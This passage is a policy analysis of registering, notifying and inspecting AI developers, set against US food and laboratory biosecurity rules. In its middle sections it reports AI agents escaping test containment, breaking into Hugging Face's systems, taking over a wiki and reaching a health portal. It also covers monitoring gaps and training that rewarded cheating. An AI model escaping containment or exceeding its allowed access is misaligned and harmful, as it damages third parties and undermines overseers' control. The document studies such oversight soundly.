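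The data-centre threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40 per cent of top speed. A cluster a quarter as powerful would not have had to be reported, yet it could have finished the same run in less than four months. The duty to report training plans would still have applied, so each trigger covered some of the cases the other missed.

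In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed regulations to make the reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify the department if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months, and then answer the department's questions. The department expected the rules to cover no more than 15 companies.

Quarterly reports are simple, but they can arrive after training has begun. A company that decided in March to start training in June would have reported by 15 April. One that decided in early April to start in May would not have had to report until 15 July, when the run might have been nearly over. Requiring companies to report within two weeks of the decision would have prevented this delay.

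The regulations never took effect. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had made them final. The food register has lasted through every change of president since 2002 because an Act of Congress requires it, and a president cannot repeal an Act alone.

### Notice to the European Commission

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a developer to notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning one capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also apply the label to models trained with fewer operations if they are similarly capable.

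The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer knows that it will. The second trigger matters more, because developers plan large computing purchases in advance. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 expect developers to estimate the total computing before the main training run begins, so they can give notice before training.

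This is a notice, since the developer does not have to wait for an answer. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used. If the Commission disagrees, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk, and the developer has further duties, such as testing it and protecting it against theft. The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

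The EU AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market. A developer that trains a model in Texas and does not intend to offer it in Europe can argue that it has nothing to notify. If the developer changes its mind a year later, the Commission may not learn of the model until long after training has ended.

### Registering in New York

New York has gone furthest towards a register of AI companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The final law uses the same thresholds as California's earlier law on frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

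The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. Only a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to register. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of running the registration system.

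The Act gives officials no grounds to refuse a complete and truthful statement, although that wording sounds like a licence. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to give the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its principal owners and three people officials can contact. The statement does not have to mention any model, training run or data centre, though the state may ask for more.

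New York has avoided some weaknesses of the food register, which originally made the name of an emergency contact optional. New York requires three contacts, and a new statement every two years or whenever something important changes. It will also publish the list of companies, without the contact details, so journalists and competitors can see who is missing.

Registration has begun, but no developer is yet in breach for not registering. In September, Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that companies would have to start registering in November. New York opened its online portal on 10 November. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the deadline as 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. The office in charge, DIGIT, is part of the state's financial regulator.

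The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for even the smallest company covered. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of certain other duties, such as sending required documents, and up to $3 million for later violations. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A well-known company would probably register anyway to avoid embarrassment.

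The revenue test leaves a larger gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model above the threshold and earn almost nothing. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts when it released the model. But it would not have to register or tell the state about the risks of using the model internally, and the clause on the attorney general's penalties names only large developers. A company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can also cover the cost of registering, so it does not need an exemption that may have been meant for small businesses.

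Every three months, large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, though DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

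### Can a state make developers speak?

The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits what a government can force a company to say. Courts are most tolerant of laws that require companies to state plain facts. In October 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed retailers' challenge to a state law that makes shops tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Two months later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued.

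The First Amendment protects opinions more than facts when the government requires businesses to report them. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state on request. The court thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, partly because it forced businesses to give opinions on a disputed subject. The assessments were not meant for publication, so keeping them confidential may not be enough to save a similar requirement. The ruling does not bind courts in New York.

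On this reasoning, New York's registration statement should be fairly safe from challenge, since names and addresses are facts. The date and size of a planned training run are also facts. The quarterly summaries are easier to challenge because a company has to describe how dangerous it thinks its own model is. The state could reply that it wants to know whether a model might help someone make a weapon, whereas California was largely concerned with what children might read.

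Congress could also override New York's register before it has been tested. The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace differing state laws, as Mondaq notes.

### From plan to release

Suppose a developer with revenue of $2 billion and customers in New York and the EU approves a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 1 March 2027. Training lasts from 1 June to 1 September. Staff then use the model for six months to write software and design experiments, and the developer releases it on 1 March 2028.

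The company will already be on New York's register, but its entry says nothing about the run. The schemes would reveal the new model at very different times:

| Scheme | Latest date of the first filing about this model | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 March 2027 | 78 days before training |
| US Commerce proposal of 2024, never adopted | 15 April 2027 | 47 days before training |
| Proposal in *Certified Safe* | Before 1 June 2027 | Training must wait for permission |
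| RAISE Act, quarterly summary | 30 October 2027 | 59 days after internal use begins |
| RAISE Act, public report on the model | 1 March 2028 | Day of release |
| Register proposed by McKernon and colleagues | Before 1 March 2028 | Any time before release |

The EU date assumes that the company knows, when it approves the run, that it will pass the threshold. The company might claim that it could not be sure until training had passed the threshold. Even then the delay would be short, because the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only a thirtieth of this run's total. At a steady pace, the company would pass it on the fourth day of training and would have to notify the Commission by about 18 June.

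The date for New York's summary comes from the state's guidance, which allows 30 days after each quarter ends. The date is right only if the company has assessed the risk of using this model by then. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company could delay mentioning the model by delaying its assessment.

If specialists need 30 days to study the plan and the company needs another 30 to make the changes they ask for, such as better protection for the weights, the lead-time condition requires notice 60 days before training. The EU notice meets this with 18 days to spare. The Commerce notice would have been 13 days short, although it would have left ample time before staff began using the model.

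In New York, the same 60 days would end on 29 December, after staff had been using the model for nearly four months. That is two months before release, so the summary could help officials prepare for what customers might do with the model. It would come too late if a thief had copied the weights in September, or if the model had evaded the company's monitoring in October, a risk the Act requires developers to manage. The public report need not appear until release, so it may give officials no advance notice.

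New York may be able to fix this without a new law. The Act lets DIGIT decide what the disclosure statement must contain, and a company has to renew its statement after any material change. If DIGIT required companies to list the large runs they planned, they would have to file again for each new plan. A developer might argue in court that the legislature wanted a register of companies and that DIGIT had turned it into something else, but the Act also allows DIGIT to consider additional reporting requirements.

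Even with earlier notice, DIGIT could do little about a plan that worried its officials. The Act provides for fines but not for orders to delay a run or a release, so officials would have to persuade the company or find another law it was breaking. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand safety measures or restrict a model's sale in the EU. Hochul has said she is considering requiring emergency switches that could isolate or shut down an out-of-control model.

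## Inspecting records and practices at AI developers

New York's register gives officials a developer's address and three contacts, but someone has to read the company's own records to find out what its models have done recently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack had ended.

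### What the records could show

An inspector in a cannery can see a dirty floor, but a visitor to an AI developer sees people typing. Most of the evidence is in the records:

| Record | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | When a run began, how much computing it used and what behaviour the developer rewarded | Training data from another model, if nobody noted where it came from |
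| Evaluation logs | Which tests a model took, what it did at each step and whether staff repeated a test until it passed | Behaviour that the tests did not provoke |
| Incident logs | What went wrong, who knew and when | Anything that nobody noticed |
| Security and access records | Who could copy the weights, and whether a model under test reached the internet | A thief using a colleague's account |
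| Internal deployment decisions | When staff began using a new model, what it was allowed to do and who objected | Decisions that managers made in conversation |

Section 306 keeps food inspectors away from research and personnel data, which would rule out much of this table.

Old logs can reveal past security incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The models should have been in sealed test environments, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

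An inspector could not easily repeat that search by hand. At ten minutes a run, it would take about 23,000 hours, or a year's work for 13 people. If she read a random sample of 1,000 runs instead, and each of the three cases occupied a single run, the sample would have about a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. She would need software to find the suspicious runs, and she could test it by planting a few invented escapes among the real logs and counting how many it found.

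Inspectors also have to interpret the logs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wants investigators to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. For example, a transcript can show that an agent left its test, and the training records might show that the developer had rewarded agents for high scores regardless of how they achieved them.

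The developer controls all these records and could alter them before an inspection. A law could require it to send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone edited it. The code would not reveal the contents of the logs, but the regulator could use it later to check that they were the originals. The fingerprint would not help if the developer had switched off logging.

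### Who would read them

A public inspectorate can use state powers to demand documents and punish false answers, but it needs staff who understand what they are reading. A team of 36 enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

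*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators will have limited expertise and access to information. It recommends starting with broad principles, closely overseeing how developers follow them, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. It argues that officials are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. An inspector who could not design a test environment could still ask the developer who would notice if a model got out of it, and how soon.

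Private auditors can add expertise the government lacks, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer periods and can watch staff make decisions. But they depend on the company for daily access and may come to see its problems the way its staff do.

Tests of AI models are unreliable, whoever runs them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the particular settings of a test. This is a good reason to inspect practices as well as models. An inspector can check whether the alarm works and whether anyone on duty has the authority to stop a run, even though nobody can predict everything an agent will do.

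### What the European Commission has asked

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. To do so, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. However, the AI Act's articles on these powers, as adopted in 2024, do not let officials enter the developer's offices.

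Even so, this is more than the Commission had in the spring, when it relied on developers' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but "four to five meetings" with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026) reports that the Commission is now building its own secure test environments.

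The AI Office sent its first binding requests in late August. In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models about outside evaluation, how they monitor models already on the market, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It sent a second set, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents inadequate and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

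On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said officials had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). So more than two months after the first requests, the regulator still had no full count, and a company can disclose only what it knows.

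In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Tests that the law may not cover

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released.

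Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably fell outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules. A European Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Bloomberg's sources suggest the escapes could instead be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

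The official's reading is a reasonable interpretation of the exemption, since a test that reaches another company's computers is no longer only a test. But under that reading, the regulator can act only after the escape. Officials could question a developer about containment beforehand only if the developer's duty began when it trained or tested a powerful model, whether or not it planned to sell the model.

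It is also unclear how serious an incident must be. In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

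The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A model that evades control without doing measurable damage may fit neither category. A similar food-safety rule would require companies to report poisonings but not a broken refrigerator. The wiki did little harm, but officials could have learned from it in the spring that OpenAI was not watching its agents closely enough.

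### State audits and a White House accord

Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of AI developers from 2028, and California will keep a register of auditors. Like an infrequent food inspection, an annual audit can find lasting weaknesses, such as a test environment that nobody monitors at weekends, but it will usually come too late to help with an individual escape. The state will benefit only if auditors also report serious findings to it directly.

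California could make auditors more independent by using its register of qualified firms to assign them to developers. The register alone would only show who is qualified, and a developer that chose its own auditor could still favour the firm that raises the fewest objections. The state could instead draw a firm at random, change it every three years and pay it from a levy on developers.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to require common testing protocols, independent assessment, monitoring for misbehaving models and an evaluation that a model must pass before release. It also wanted developers to give prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls. The Next Web objected that large laboratories already do everything on the list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller rivals. That may be true of the testing rules, but a duty to notify would have applied to OpenAI's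 conduct that summer.

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The accord states that its measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

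On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They are also to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold the first board reviews by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates make it easier to see which companies fall behind, but the accord imposes no penalty.

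### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI promised the same within days. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and question staff. It chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first evaluator.

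Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, its first choice of evaluator. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter setting minimum conditions for such evaluators, including control of their own findings and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reports that the letter also opposes other significant business between evaluators and the laboratories they assess. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

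Publication has been harder to settle than access. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed this account of its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

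METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what such access can achieve. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received the fullest set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that they drafted and redacted the report partly with the worry that it might deter other companies from inviting evaluators after an incident. An inspector with a legal right to the transcripts would not have depended on such invitations.

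Employees can help evaluators find what the company has not shown them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI rejects this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, a law protecting staff who give safety information to an approved evaluator could remove some of the doubt.

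### Which duty would have brought the state in sooner

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not notice for days, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI system had broken in, but did not know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

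In June, OpenAI's technology had also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. The two cases test the duties differently:

| Duty | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gives officials someone to call after the attack | The same, once somebody notices |
| Advance notice of risky tests | Lets officials ask about containment before the test | Helps only if the activity was one that needed notice |
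| Annual audit | Might find weak monitoring beforehand | Might find weak monitoring beforehand |
| Report by the developer within five days of discovery | By 25 July | In August, or the first days of September |
| Report by the victim | By 16 July | Only if the portal's operator noticed |
| Constant monitoring, with alerts to the state | Possibly during the attack | Possibly in June |

In the Medicare case, a strict reporting deadline would have helped most with the delay after OpenAI learned of the access. A deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the time between the access and its discovery, which was at least a month and perhaps nearly three. Foreign reporting rules might not help Australia either, since a report to regulators in Brussels would reach the Australian government only if someone passed it on.

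A reporting deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public a day after identifying its agents. Hugging Face, the victim, knew of the attack before OpenAI did. If it had been required to tell a government office at once, officials could have called every registered frontier developer and told each to search its logs for the attack. That might have identified the source several days earlier, though probably not before 13 July. A register could therefore help in such cases, provided officials can demand an immediate answer.

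Only constant monitoring could have involved the government while the agents were still active. The developer would have to do most of it, since no inspectorate could watch millions of actions an hour. Inspectors could test the monitoring with a drill in which a harmless program tries to leave the test environment on a Saturday night, and time how long it takes someone to stop it and call the authorities. The July attack ran over a weekend, so a drill might have exposed the weakness in monitoring even though inspectors could not have known about the software flaw the agents used.

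Advance notice comes second, because it would let officials arrange the drill before a dangerous test. Developers would have to give notice of tests as well as training runs, early enough for officials to act on it. Officials would also need people who understand containment, because otherwise they would learn only the date from the notice.

### Managed access to secrets

Inspectors with full access to an AI developer's records could leak its training methods, which may be worth billions of dollars. Yet evaluators need some of the information that companies want to hide in order to judge a model's risk, according to Reuters. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty banning such weapons, addresses this problem through a procedure called managed access.

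Under the treaty, a member country can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. The inspected country cannot simply refuse, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Several of its methods would suit AI:

| Protection under the Convention | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers and cover equipment | Hide descriptions of training methods that have no bearing on the inspection |
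| Test samples only for listed chemicals or what they break down into | Run an agreed search that reports only whether a model contacted an outside system |
| Let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random | Let them choose 50 test runs and read those in full |
| Exceptionally, admit only one inspector to part of a site | Let one inspector read the most sensitive transcripts on a company computer, without copying them |

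If the inspected country restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. This prevents it from blocking an inspection just by claiming secrecy. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model could reach the internet during a test, and the developer refuses to show her the model's code. The developer could instead let her examine the network connections and try to send a message out. If the message gets through, she knows the model could have reached the internet.

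Chemical inspectors can look for substances on a list, but there is no agreed list of dangerous AI behaviour. A developer's most valuable secret may also be the training method that causes its agents to cheat. Hiding that method would defeat the inspection, so the inspector should see it under strict rules on copying and disclosure. The treaty offers little evidence about how well these compromises work under pressure, because no country requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

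The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for challenge inspections would not suit AI. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. This would give an AI developer too much time, because logs can be deleted in seconds, while a chemical plant is hard to clean completely even in five days. An AI inspection should therefore begin with an order to preserve the logs, which could stay sealed while a judge heard any objection.

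Rules for inspectors need similar care. Reuters reports that the laboratories have discussed having employees observe embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. An observer could stop someone from copying a training method, but could also discourage an engineer from reporting a problem, so evaluators should be able to interview staff alone. A ban on working for rivals would protect secrets but spread a small number of experts even more thinly. A public inspectorate would have to move its staff between companies, but could rely on criminal penalties for leaks instead.

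## Does the food precedent support duties on laboratories?

An AI developer that opens its transcripts to an inspector gives up far more than a cannery that sends the FDA its address. People who want new duties on laboratories can still appeal to the food rules, which made a whole industry report to the government as a precaution. Their argument would run like this:

1. The state may require information about private activity that could cause mass harm.
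2. The food rules show that it can do so quickly, at many sites, without approving each one.
3. High-risk laboratories resemble food businesses in the respects that matter.
4. So similar duties on those laboratories are justified.

Unlike a court ruling, the food precedent is not binding. It shows only that registration and inspection duties are possible. Whether they are justified for laboratories also depends on whether they would prevent enough harm to be worth their cost.

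### What the state may ask

Only one member of Congress voted against the final version of the Bioterrorism Act, and few people dispute that officials may ask for basic facts. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that other industries already have reporting duties, such as the financial disclosures that a 1934 law requires of American companies. They warn that officials who don't understand an industry may regulate the wrong things.

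How the state uses the information matters more. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, argues that classifying AI research would be a classic "prior restraint", an official ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts seldom allow such bans. A duty to report an experiment avoids most of this problem because the scientist can still publish the results, but the limits on compelled opinions and on searches still apply.

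The weak part of the claim is the phrase "could cause mass harm", which also covers a waterworks or a firm that hires out lorries. Congress did not ask for proof that any particular warehouse was dangerous, and it hardly needed to, because owners only had to fill in a short form. A heavier duty needs better evidence. Plague bacteria have killed people for centuries, but the case that a future AI model would be dangerous rests largely on forecasts that experts dispute. Those forecasts may justify asking a developer for its address without justifying making it wait for permission.

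### What the food rules achieved

The FDA opened its register 16 months after President Bush signed the Act, for an industry that nobody had counted, and it did not have to approve any sites. But the register filled slowly and contained many errors, and the FDA still cannot enforce the rule on lot codes that Congress ordered in 2011. The food rules are therefore good evidence that a government can quickly set up a simple list, but poor evidence that it can quickly set up records good enough for a fast trace.

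No public evidence shows that any of the food duties stopped an attack. Even a long period without one would be weak evidence that they work. Suppose that, without the duties, someone would carry out a mass poisoning once every 50 years on average. The chance of 20 years without an attack would be 67 per cent if the duties had no effect and 82 per cent if they halved the risk.

Defenders of the food rules can fairly reply that the rules also help with ordinary contamination, which happens every year and gives officials regular practice. Officials would get much less practice with a laboratory register, because few laboratory accidents reach the public. Its supporters would have to justify it mainly by the rare disaster it might prevent, and that benefit is the hardest to demonstrate.

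### How far a laboratory resembles a cannery

| Feature | Food business | High-risk laboratory | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Usually known, with standard tests | May be new, with no test yet | Weakens it |
| Product | Batches that officials can follow and hold | Organisms that multiply, or files that people can copy | Weakens it |
| Most useful records | Deliveries | Research notes, inventories and logs | Weakens it |
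| Number in the United States | About 75,000 sites subject to inspection | Some 1,650 level 3 laboratories, and at most 15 AI companies by an official estimate in 2024 | Makes duties easier to enforce |

Food inspectors know about salmonella and how to test for it. AI models can have dangerous abilities that their developers neither expect nor detect, as Anderljung and colleagues stress. Engineered microbes raise a similar difficulty. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a 2010 National Research Council report on whether regulators could judge a microbe by its genes instead of by a list of names. The council's committee concluded that predictions from genes would not be certain enough for regulation for decades, perhaps more than a century.

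This is a serious problem for a list of dangerous organisms, but less so for a register of places. The food register includes warehouses regardless of what they store. A register of every laboratory that grows human pathogens would likewise include the one that made an unexpectedly dangerous virus.

The food precedent is weaker for tracing, because a contagious virus keeps spreading during the search. If infections double every five days, they will grow 16-fold during a 20-day trace. AI weights can spread even faster. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a language model. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, people had posted the weights on several websites. A complete list of recipients might have revealed the source of the leak, but nobody could have used it to recall the copies.

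Tracing a virus to its laboratory would still have some value. It may help doctors identify the strain they are treating, and officials can then prevent a second release from the same building. But records that officials open only after people fall ill would help much less in a laboratory disaster than in a case of food poisoning.

Opponents of laboratory inspection could even cite the food rules in their favor. Section 306 keeps research data from food inspectors, so Congress evidently thought such data deserved protection even months after the anthrax letters. Supporters could reply that the same Act gave officials much wider powers over laboratories, but that argument relies on the Act's laboratory provisions, not on the food rules.

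The small number of laboratories helps the case for oversight. The FDA's 432 food investigators have about 174 domestic sites each, besides the foreign ones. If the same number of people inspected 1,650 laboratories, each would have fewer than four. They would need different training, but they would have time to look closely. The small number also removes a good reason for keeping the duties light. Nobody could have judged the safety of 420,000 food sites before letting them open, but a competent authority might be able to do so for 15 companies.

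### Moving abroad, hiding and becoming a target

A food company cannot avoid FDA registration by moving abroad, because it must be registered to ship food to the United States. Import checks could not enforce registration in the same way for a laboratory whose main product is knowledge.

There is little sign that the select agent rules drove work overseas. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports that more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up research on select agents rather than comply, but giving up research is different from moving it abroad. Morse, a CDC scientist, was not a neutral reviewer, because he had helped design the first controls in 1996. Other countries also tightened their rules after 2001. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* lists the three strictest countries as Canada, Singapore and France, whose rules carry judicial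 penalties.

AI work is easier to move, since a developer can rent computers abroad while its staff stay at home. A law could reduce this problem by applying to the company, or to anyone who sells to the country's citizens, wherever the computers are.

Some people will evade registration, as the operator of the Reedley warehouse probably would have. Honest people may also destroy microbes rather than register them. When the select agent rules took effect, some scientists said that curators were destroying collections for this reason. Morse found too little data to confirm how often this happened, and notes that officials tried to find new homes for unwanted collections. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite 13 documented cases by 2016 in which people destroyed collections because they were unsure which microbes the list covered. A researcher who only had to fill in a form would have less reason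 to destroy a collection than one who needed locks, alarms and background checks.

A register can also attract thieves and spies. McKernon and colleagues mention the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. They would leave detailed hardware information out of an AI register, partly because a data centre's location could help someone attack it, but an inspector needs to know that location.

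One compromise would be to keep addresses and holdings in separate files. Local health officials and firefighters could see the addresses, while a much smaller group could see what each laboratory holds. Thieves would learn far more from a leaked list of which freezer contains which virus than from the addresses of large laboratories, many of which they can already find without a register.

### What the stricter rules cost research

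Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for signs that the laws had damaged research. They compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after the laws, excluding reviews and other work that the rules would not have affected. They counted papers and authors, and used joint authorship to identify collaborating institutions. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. They also divided the number of papers on each organism by its US research funding, and telephoned researchers to ask whether the results matched their experience.

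The field had grown. Scientists published more papers each year, new authors arrived and more institutions took part, although many of the newcomers soon left. The researchers on the telephone mostly reported more collaboration, but complained that transfers and paperwork slowed it down. The main damage was to efficiency:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper |
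|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | From about $59,000 to $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | From about $71,000 to $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | From about $38,000 to $59,000 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But the cost per paper also rose by about half for *Klebsiella*, which the select agent rules do not cover. After adjusting for that rise, the cost per paper increased about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

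Even the adjusted figures probably overstate the laws' effect. The team could not match funding to particular papers, as CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) notes. Morse adds that they did not account for changes in the kind of research, the price of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories, or universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Research funding also rose after 2001, and some of the new money may have gone into work that took years to produce a paper. Some government agencies added stricter rules of their own, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. The laws very likely made research more expensive, but the study cannot separate their effect from other changes at the time. The cost figures support The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, better than the growth in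 papers and authors does.

Other evidence points to a real burden. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an estimate that the select agent rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20 per cent said the rules were affecting their collaborations. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

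Counting papers per dollar leaves out research that never began. Berger (2018) collected case studies of the rules' negative effects, including abandoned projects and lost chances to train scientists. Morse reports more than 400 registered institutions at the end of 2012, compared with 230 in 2024, and the number of people with approved access fell by about a third. Some institutions may have left because of the burden, but changes to the list or in funding could also explain the decline.

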